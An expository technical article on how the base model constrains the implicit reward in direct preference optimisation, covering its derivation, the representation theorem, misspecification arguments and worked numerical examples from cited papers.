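# How the choice of base model constrains the implicit reward in direct preference optimisation

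## How DPO turns a language model into a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate network, the reward model, to score responses, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. DPO has no separate network and instead computes a response's score, called the implicit reward, from the language model itself. The implicit reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability before training, multiplied by a constant.

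Preference training starts from a base model, which has been pretrained on a large body of text and usually also given supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example responses. The implicit reward comes only from this model and the preference data, so the choice of base model directly affects it. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Tülu 2 and Llama 3 Instruct among the models trained with DPO or its variants. He judges that the choice between such algorithms matters far less than the initial model and the data.

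The quality of the implicit reward matters even if a developer running DPO never looks at it. DPO trains the policy (the language model in training, seen as a distribution over responses) to be the best one for that reward, so errors in the reward are also errors in the policy. Some developers also use the reward directly to label new responses for further rounds of training, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes methods that split it into a reward for each word fragment, as feedback for reinforcement learning.

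### Preference pairs and the explicit reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The judge may be a person or another language model. To get from such verdicts to a numerical score, both RLHF and DPO normally assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It posits a reward $r(x,y)$ for every response and makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend on the difference between their rewards:

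$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 about 73% and a difference of 3 about 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, and DPO depends on this property.

In RLHF an explicit reward model estimates $r$. It is a language model, often the SFT model, with a linear layer on top. The network reads the prompt and the response and computes a hidden representation $h_{x,y}$, a vector that would ordinarily serve to predict the next word fragment. The added layer takes the inner product of this vector with a vector of learned weights $u$, and the result is a single number:

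$$r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$$

Training minimises $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$ averaged over the pairs, which pushes the score of each chosen response above that of its rejected partner.

### From the reward to the policy and back

The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

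The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalises the policy for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a copy of the base model. This penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, so the coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

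RLHF usually attacks this problem with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy. But the problem has an exact solution on paper. Write the KL divergence out as an average and divide everything by $-\beta$, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right] = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

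This would be another KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It is not one, because its values over all responses do not sum to 1. Dividing it by that sum,

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

makes it one, at the price of an extra term $-\log Z(x)$ that does not depend on $\pi$ and so has no influence on the solution. What remains is a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the rescaled denominator. Its minimum is zero, and only equality reaches it:

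$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. The derivation in the appendix of the DPO paper assumes that $\pi$ can be any distribution, but a real network can produce only those that some setting of its parameters yields.

As a recipe for computing the policy the formula is of little use, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. A vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments allows about $10^{450}$ responses of 100 fragments each. Rafailov and colleagues instead ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

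$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term needs only two probabilities, and a language model can compute both. The second term is still intractable, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the term is the same for both, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference. What is left is a preference probability written entirely in terms of the policy and the reference model. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and without the term that cancels, the reward becomes the implicit reward:

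$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Maximising the likelihood of the observed preferences then yields the DPO loss for a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

It is the loss of the explicit reward model, with the scaled log ratio in the place of the linear layer's output.

The implicit reward leaves out the cancelled term $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it is good only for comparing responses to the same prompt, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) notes. If a response to one prompt has a reward of 0.2 and a response to another has a reward of 0.1, we can't conclude that the first is better in any absolute sense.

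### One pair, worked through

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the default in the DPO paper. The reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −42.0 and the rejected one −40.0. These are natural logarithms of the probability of a whole response, so large negative values are normal. After some training, the policy gives them −41.5 and −43.0, respectively.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
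|---|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability | −42.0 | −40.0 | −2.0 |
| Policy log-probability | −41.5 | −43.0 | 1.5 |
| Log ratio, policy to reference | 0.5 | −3.0 | 3.5 |
| Implicit reward (log ratio × 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The margin of 0.35 corresponds to a predicted preference of $\sigma(0.35)$, about 0.59, for the chosen response, and a loss of about 0.53 on the pair. Yet the reference model makes the rejected response more than seven times as likely as the chosen one, since $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.4. The reward depends only on how much each response's probability has changed from its value under the reference model.

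Under the closed-form optimum, a reward advantage of 0.35 at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $e^{3.5}$, about 33. This changes the reference model's odds of 7.4 to 1 against the chosen response to about 4.5 to 1 in its favour. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same advantage would only double the odds, and the rejected response would remain more likely. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model for the same gain in reward. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared values of $\beta$ on two 7-billion-parameter base models and found that lowering $\beta$ generally improved the policy's responses, up to a point.

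The table also shows a weakness of the loss, which depends only on the margin. If training had taken the policy's log-probabilities to −43.0 and −47.0, both responses would be less likely than at the start and both rewards would be negative, at −0.10 and −0.70. But the margin would be 0.60, so the loss would still be lower than at the start. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert points to a training run of the small open model Olmo 1B in which the margin widens while the log-probability of the chosen responses can still drift down.

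### Where the base model enters

The base model affects the implicit reward most visibly through the denominator, which contains the reference model's probabilities. The reward measures change relative to these probabilities, and the loss treats them as fixed. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that wrote the responses in the preference data as the reference. When that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune a substitute on the chosen responses. They had to do this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, in their dialogue experiment because the responses came from an unknown large model. This warm-up is common practice, and *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) says that it makes the reference model match the preference data better and training more stable.

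The base model is also the numerator's starting point, because the policy begins with its parameters. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the probability of a response as

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,h_{x,y_{<k}}\big)_{y_k}$$

Here $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden representation of the prompt together with the response up to position $k$. The unembedding matrix $U$ has one row for every entry in the model's vocabulary. Multiplying it by the hidden representation gives each possible next entry a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. An explicit reward model built on the same network applies a weight vector, used only for the reward, to the single hidden representation of the complete text. The implicit reward uses the hidden representation at every position and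 multiplies each by $U$, which the model also uses to generate text. What the base model has learned about good and bad responses can therefore affect the implicit reward only through the scores that $U$ produces.

Then there is the tokeniser, the fixed procedure that cuts text into the entries of the vocabulary, called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, computes it in exactly this way, leaving out the constant $\beta$:

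$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log\pi_\theta(t_i\mid c_i) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t_i\mid c_i)\big]$$

where $t_i$ is the $i$-th token and $c_i$ everything before it. A word that one base model's tokeniser keeps whole adds a single term to the sum, and a tokeniser that breaks the word into three pieces makes it add three. The subtraction at each position also requires the policy and the reference model to share a tokeniser, which they do automatically when one is a copy of the other. Developers can replace the reference model, and training changes the parameters, but ordinary DPO leaves the tokeniser as it found it.

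### The reward before training

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log ratio is $\log 1 = 0$ and the implicit reward is zero for every response. The predicted preference is therefore 50% for each pair, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. This holds for any base model. Even if the base model already gives helpful answers far more probability than unhelpful ones, the implicit reward does not reflect this, because each response's probability is divided by itself.

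What differs between base models is how the reward moves once training starts. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient, raising the log-probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. The factor with $\sigma$ is a weight that increases as the implicit reward favours the rejected response more strongly. When training begins, all rewards are zero and the weight is one half for every pair, even the pair in the table, which the reference model orders wrongly by a factor of seven. Once the margin reaches 0.35, the weight has dropped to about 0.41. The two gradients in the square brackets, however, depend on the base model's parameters from the outset. They determine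 how a step taken for one pair changes the probabilities, and therefore the rewards, of other responses, including ones absent from the training data.

### Measuring the reward

The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success, so an untrained implicit reward scores exactly 0.5, the same as guessing. For a given policy and reference model, $\beta$ doesn't affect ranking accuracy, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The size of the margin doesn't affect it either, so a correctly ranked pair with a reward difference of 0.01 counts as much as one with a difference of 3.

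Papers do not use the term consistently. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this quantity reward accuracy, and use "ranking accuracy" for how often the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, without comparing it to a reference model. The two measures can give different results for the same pair. If training had moved the policy's log-probabilities in the worked pair only to −41.5 and −40.5, the rewards would be 0.05 and −0.05, which is the right order, but the rejected response would still be 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because a deployed model draws its answers from the policy, not from the ratio. This is reasonable for a policy that will write answers, but when the log ratio is used to label or select responses,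 reward accuracy is the relevant measure.

Neither measure shows how good the policy's own answers are. Ranking accuracy tests the reward on responses supplied by others, whereas judging the policy requires sampling new responses from it and having people or another model compare them with competing responses. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to tell whether a list of points in a network forms a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, but the model did not generate a single correct cycle when asked to. They chose this synthetic task because checking a cycle is far easier than finding one, but it is enough to prove that the implicit reward can be accurate even when the policy cannot write the right answer.

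In ordinary training, the reward's quality can still affect the model's answers indirectly, when the reward is used to choose preference pairs. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained an instruction-tuned Gemma-2B model with DPO, then ran two further rounds in which they used a reward to pick the best and worst of the model's new responses as preference pairs. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, the model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 11.1% when they used its own implicit reward, and to 13.9% when they used an explicit reward model. This is one small model on one benchmark, but the direction of the difference is what we would expect if the explicit reward model made fewer mistakes on unfamiliar responses.

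Lin and colleagues found that implicit rewards had lower ranking accuracy on unfamiliar data, by 3% on average, and they argue that the quality of such a reward depends on the generative power of the underlying language model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward compatible with the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent in the form of a log ratio. These claims are compatible because a particular network trained on a finite set of pairs may not learn the distribution over responses that would express the reward accurately. Researchers disagree about what in the base model limits the reward that is learned.

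## The view that nothing is lost by expressing the reward through the policy

On one view, the base model does not limit the reward, because the log ratio is just another way of writing a reward down. A policy could then learn any preferences that an explicit reward model can learn, whichever base model it starts from. A theorem in the original DPO paper supports this view, as does a later proof that training a policy directly on preferences has the same solutions as training a reward model first.

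### Rewards that count as the same

Preference data reveal only differences between rewards. Rafailov and colleagues therefore call two rewards $r$ and $r'$ equivalent if the gap between them depends on the prompt alone:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

Two rewards belong to the same equivalence class if, for each question, their scores differ by the same amount on every answer. Suppose one reward scores two answers to a medical question 2 and 1, and another scores them 7 and 6. The two rewards can be equivalent if the second also scores every other answer to that question 5 points higher. The difference can be any other number, such as −3, for the next question.

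The shift $f(x)$ is safe to ignore for two reasons. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because $f(x)$ cancels just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did in the derivation of DPO, so no amount of comparison data could distinguish them. They also have the same optimal policy. In the closed-form solution, the shift multiplies $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ for every response. It multiplies the normalising sum $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so the factor cancels. A training method therefore only has to find one reward in the right equivalence class.

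### The representation theorem

Suppose that $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every equivalence class then contains exactly one reward of the form

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is some probability distribution over responses.

To show that at least one exists, take any reward $r$ and its optimal policy $\pi_r$. By the rearranged closed-form solution, the scaled log ratio of $\pi_r$ to the reference model equals $r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)$. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the scaled log ratio is in the same class as $r$.

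Only one distribution gives a log ratio in each class. If two distributions $\pi$ and $\pi'$ both give log ratios in the same class, their log ratios differ by some $f(x)$, so $\pi'(y\mid x) = \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Both distributions sum to 1 over all responses, so summing both sides gives $e^{f(x)/\beta} = 1$. Therefore $f(x) = 0$ and $\pi' = \pi$.

A small example shows what the theorem implies for the choice of base model. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a prompt has only three possible responses, with true rewards of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 (the logarithms of 4, 2 and 1). Two base models assign quite different probabilities to these responses.

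| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| First base model: probability before training | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Optimal policy | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Implicit reward | 0.69 | 0.00 | −0.69 |
| Second base model: probability before training | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Optimal policy | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Implicit reward | 0.29 | −0.41 | −1.10 |

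Under both base models, A beats B by 0.69 and B beats C by 0.69, apart from rounding, as in the true reward. The two implicit rewards differ by a constant of about 0.41. With infinite data and an unrestricted choice of distributions, the base model therefore changes only how the reward is written, and anyone who used the two policies only to compare responses to the same prompt would get the same results. The base model still affects the answers, since the first policy gives response A half the time and the second gives it 80% of the time.

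The reference model must give every response a positive probability. If a response had probability zero, its log ratio would be undefined and the optimal policy could never produce it, however high its reward. Language models easily meet this condition because a softmax never outputs an exact zero, although the probabilities can be minute. A more demanding condition is implicit in the words "some probability distribution", since the proof constructs $\pi_r$ by formula without showing that any network could produce it.

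### The same optima with or without a reward model

The representation theorem concerns what a log ratio can express. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) instead compare the training procedures. They call DPO offline, because it uses only a fixed set of preference pairs, and two-stage RLHF online, because the policy also trains on new responses it generates.

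It is unclear why training a separate reward model first would ever help. That model learns only from the preference pairs, so using it can lose information about what people prefer but can't add any. The new responses the policy generates during reinforcement learning don't add any either, because no person judges them.

The simplest version of the result leaves out the reference model, sets $\beta$ to 1 and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, $H(\pi)$, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. A policy's reward for a response is then $\log\pi(y\mid x)$. The result depends on the assumption that the reward models under consideration cover exactly the same functions as these log-probabilities.

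Training a policy offline and training a reward model minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss on the same pairs over the same set of functions, so they must have the same solutions. If the policy $\hat\pi$ minimises the loss, so does the reward model $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$.

Second, reinforcement learning on that reward model looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big] + H(\pi) = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi\big)$$

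The maximum is zero, and only $\pi = \hat\pi$ reaches it. Reinforcement learning thus ends at the policy that offline training had already found.

This argument does not depend on which pairs are in the data or how many there are, so Swamy and colleagues can claim the equivalence regardless of coverage. However, the later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to ICLR 2026, refers to the same *set* of optima, and with poor coverage that set can be large. Suppose the data compare only responses A and B, and judges prefer A three times out of four. The loss is then lowest whenever A is three times as likely as B. A policy with probabilities of 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04 for A, B and C meets this condition, and so does one with 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96, even though the first ranks C last and the second ranks it first. Both policies are optima of both procedures, and the theorem does not determine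 which one a given training run will reach.

The equivalence needs a further assumption when the reference model is included, as DPO requires. The DPO solution has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\cdot\hat\pi$, and the proof works only if the policy class contains both $\hat\pi$ and this normalised product, each computed without restrictions on the policy class. A network might be able to produce two distributions but not their product. The equivalence therefore depends on the base model once the policy class is restricted.

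Both results also assume the Bradley-Terry model. When a dataset pools people with different tastes, the majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward can reproduce such a cycle. This problem affects explicit reward models just as much as implicit ones.

### The assumption that fails for a transformer

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the derivation of DPO assumes a tabular policy class, meaning one that contains every possible distribution, as if the model stored a separate adjustable probability for each pair of prompt and response. Real language models violate this assumption because a transformer has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses to even one prompt. The rewards that such a model can express as log ratios therefore form a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space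 of all rewards.

If the true reward lies on that surface, DPO with unlimited data recovers it, and Gopalan and colleagues show that the resulting policy is the one RLHF would reach. If the true reward lies elsewhere, DPO is misspecified and converges to a nearby point on the surface. That point depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case in which DPO reverses a preference even though the data are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

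In this setting, the choice of base model can change which rewards are expressible, not just shift the reward by a constant. The expressible rewards are $\beta\log\pi_\theta - \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for all parameter settings $\theta$. If $\pi_\theta$ could be any distribution, these would include a reward from every equivalence class, even with a different $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. When $\pi_\theta$ is restricted to a limited set of distributions, changing $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ shifts the whole set of expressible rewards, so a reward that was expressible with one base model may not be expressible with another.

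A defender of the equivalence view can reasonably reply that counting parameters does not show that the excluded rewards matter. Nearly all of the rewards outside the surface are arbitrary tables of numbers that match nobody's preferences. Human preferences have regularities, and a large pretrained network may approximate them very closely. Explicit reward models also have a finite number of parameters, and the simplest of Swamy and colleagues' theorems requires only that both sides use the same class, which can be a restricted one.

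The two classes are probably not the same in practice. Explicit and implicit rewards use the network's hidden representations differently, so they may not be able to express the same functions even when they start from the same network. Developers also sometimes use networks of different sizes. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an RLHF system from 2022 that paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

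### Expressing a reward, finding it and ranking new responses

The subtitle of the DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", can suggest that some policy has a log ratio equivalent to the true reward, that DPO training finds this policy, and that the trained log ratio correctly ranks responses outside the training data. The representation theorem proves only the first of these three claims.

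The policy that matches the true reward can be hard to find, even when the policy class contains it. The DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the reward margin between the two responses grows, and never reaches a minimum. If each pair has a single preference label, a model free to choose any distribution would widen every margin without limit, and the resulting reward would be far from the true one. The equivalence proofs avoid such problems by assuming exact optimisation.

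Shi and colleagues show that the amount of data also matters. They construct a task in which both DPO and RLHF could express the right solution, but the true reward depends on only $k$ of the $d$ features of a response. With $n$ comparisons, the error of DPO's estimate is at least of order $d/n$. Reward learning in RLHF can exploit the fact that most features are irrelevant, and its error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. With 10,000 features, 10 of which matter, and 10,000 comparisons, these bounds are 1 and about 0.1, ignoring constants. The explicit reward model has a large advantage here, but the task is constructed and the data are limited. Beyond roughly a million comparisons, the lower bound for DPO falls below the upper bound for RLHF, so the bounds no longer show that either method is better.

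The claim about new responses is the hardest to reconcile with the equivalence view, because the theorem relies on a tabular policy class, which cannot generalise. If every response has its own adjustable score, a comparison between A and B changes only the scores of A and B. The probabilities of all other responses to the prompt are multiplied by the same factor, so their implicit rewards are equal. Ranking accuracy on pairs of unseen responses would stay at exactly 0.5. A transformer can do better only because different responses share parameters, so a training step on one pair also changes the rewards of others, in a way that depends on the base model. The base model is therefore irrelevant only if the data cover every response that anyone will want to rank, or if the reward is useless for the rest.

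Rafailov and colleagues' experiments seemed to favour DPO. They trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO at most 57%. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%. However, these figures measure the policies' summaries, and PPO's weaker results need not come from a worse reward. In their test on film reviews, DPO outperformed PPO even when PPO had access to the true reward, so PPO must have failed to optimise that reward fully. Rafailov and colleagues call the news result initial evidence and leave open how DPO generalises compared with an explicit reward model.

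*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* controls for more. It uses the same Reddit task and gives both procedures the same SFT model, preference pairs and DPO loss. The explicit reward model also starts from that SFT model. For online training, the policy generates 25 summaries per post, and the summaries that the reward model ranks best and worst form a new preference pair. If the equivalence held in practice, training on these new pairs should make no difference.

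| Share of wins against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4o | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Longer training doesn't explain the gap, because a second pass of offline DPO over the data raised the smaller model's score only to 52.2%. So an explicit reward model could improve a policy that had already trained on all the same human judgements.

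*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also compares the rewards directly, by the likelihood they assign to people's choices on held-out pairs. A reward that always predicted 50% would score 0.5. On Pythia-1.4B, DPO's implicit reward scored 0.526, a version of it without a reference model scored 0.567, and the explicit reward model scored 0.593. On Pythia-2.8B, the scores were 0.545, 0.598 and 0.610, in the same order. The held-out pairs come from the same source as the training data, so the implicit reward did worse even without a change of subject or style.

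Likelihood depends on the size of the margins as well as their sign, so part of this gap could come from margins that are too small rather than from wrong rankings. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because the explicit reward model again came first and DPO's reward last when the researchers used each reward to pick the best of up to 25 summaries, a test that depends only on how the reward orders them. A more serious weakness is that the explicit reward model trained with a learning rate ten times as high as DPO's. The researchers had found that a low rate gave better DPO policies, but the rate that produces the best policy may not produce the most accurate reward. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the reward is simpler to learn than the policy, even when each determines the other.

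## The view that the model class limits which rewards can be expressed

An implicit reward can also be poor because no setting of the network's parameters can express the true reward. More data and longer training do not fix this. Gopalan (2025) argued in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* that in such cases DPO can leave a model worse than it was before training. The base model matters here because its architecture determines the policy class and its trained parameters are the policy's starting point.

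### DPO as a projection

The rewards that a policy class can express as log ratios form a surface with at most as many dimensions as the policy has adjustable parameters. The DPO loss determines which of these rewards training reaches.

Suppose the data are unlimited and a share $p^*$ of judges prefers response $y$ to response $y'$. If the implicit reward predicts a share $p_\theta$, the average DPO loss on this pair is

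$$-p^*\log p_\theta - (1-p^*)\log(1-p_\theta) = \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta) + H(p^*)$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ reflects how much the judges disagree, and training cannot change it. If the data compare the pair $n_{x,y,y'}$ times, DPO therefore minimises

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a weighted projection of the true reward onto the surface. If the true reward lies off the surface, at least one term must stay positive, and the counts determine which pairs have larger errors. This result does not depend on the optimiser or a shortage of data.

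### The directions that the base model supplies

The surface of a real network is too complicated to describe as a whole, but close to the base model it is nearly flat. If $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's parameters, a first-order approximation of the implicit reward is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) \approx \beta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the response's log-probability rises as that parameter increases. Each parameter thus gives every response a score, and a response's implicit reward is a weighted sum of its scores, with the same weights for all responses. DPO adjusts only the weights in this sum, because pretraining and fine-tuning have already fixed the scores.

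If the log-probabilities of two responses to a prompt have the same gradient under the base model, any small parameter change affects both log-probabilities equally, so the two responses get the same implicit reward. Two base models with the same architecture have the same policy class, but their gradients generally differ, so small parameter changes can produce different rewards in each. Freezing some layers removes the reward patterns that come from changing those layers' parameters.

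The approximation is more accurate when $\beta$ is large. A reward difference of 1 requires the log ratios to differ by 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and by 0.1 when $\beta$ is 10, so with a large $\beta$ the policy can express the reward while staying close to the base model. Gopalan and colleagues picture a large $\beta$ as stretching the surface, which flattens it around the starting point. In their proof, the error of the approximation is at most proportional to $\beta$ times the squared distance from $\theta_0$. Since that distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\beta$, the bound on the error does too.

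### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. There is one prompt with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each gives the equivalent rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $t$:

$$\pi_t = \frac{1}{e^{t}+e^{-t}+1}\,\big(e^{t},\; e^{-t},\; 1\big)$$

The base model has $t=0$ and gives each response a probability of one third. Raising $t$ makes A more likely and B less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. The implicit rewards are $(\beta t, -\beta t, 0)$, up to a constant that cancels in every comparison. The surface is a straight line here, so the linear approximation is exact. With $a = \beta t$, we can compare the reward differences that the policy can express with the true ones.

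| Pair | True reward difference | Implicit reward difference | Value of $a$ that makes them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −1 | $2a$ | −0.5 |
| A minus C | 1 | $a$ | 1 |
| B minus C | 2 | $-a$ | −2 |

No value of $a$ fits more than one row. No value gives even the correct order, B then A then C, because a positive $a$ gives A, C, B and a negative $a$ gives B, C, A. The implicit reward therefore ranks at most two of the three pairs correctly, and it ranks two correctly only when $a$ is negative.

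The loss is convex in $a$, so its slope at $a=0$ shows on which side the minimum lies. Each comparison adds the predicted probability minus the true one, multiplied by the rate at which the reward difference changes with $a$. For A against B this is $(0.5-0.269)\times 2$, or 0.462. For B against C it is $(0.5-0.881)\times(-1)$, or 0.381, and for A against C it is $0.5-0.731$, or −0.231. If the data contain $k$ comparisons of A with C for every one of each other pair, the slope is

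$$0.462 + 0.381 - 0.231\,k$$

This slope is zero when $k$ is about 3.65. When $k$ is smaller, the slope is positive, the minimum lies at a negative $a$, and DPO ranks B above A. When $k$ is larger, DPO ranks A above B, although 73% of judges prefer B. Every judgement in the data is genuine, and a larger sample with the same proportions would give the same result.

Two-stage RLHF, which trains an explicit reward model, avoids the problem if that model can express the rewards 1, 2 and 0. The model then learns these rewards whatever the proportions, provided the comparisons link all three responses. The second stage searches the same restricted line for the best policy. The base model is on that line and has no KL penalty, so the best policy's average reward is at least as high as the base model's. For large $\beta$ the solution is close to $t=-1/(2\beta)$. The table gives the results for $\beta=1$,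 where the exact solution is about −1.0.

| | $t$ | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, A and C compared ten times as often | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Two-stage solution with the exact reward | −1.0 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.42 |

With the lopsided data, DPO leaves the policy worse than the base model. A smaller $\beta$ makes the reversal more extreme, because the best $a$ stays at 0.40 while $t$ equals $a/\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ the policy would choose A 98% of the time and the best response, B, about once in 3,000. Gopalan and colleagues also tried two variants of DPO on the same data. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, and DPOP penalises drops in the probability of chosen responses. Both also moved the policy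 the wrong way, but only to $t=0.10$.

This is more worrying if real data are often so lopsided. If the base model had written the responses, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend, its uniform distribution would make all three pairs equally common, and the reversal would not occur. But developers often train on public datasets whose responses come from other models, and most of these datasets compare a given response with just one other. The reversal can occur even when the base model covers every response well, since the uniform model in this example gives each one a probability of a third.

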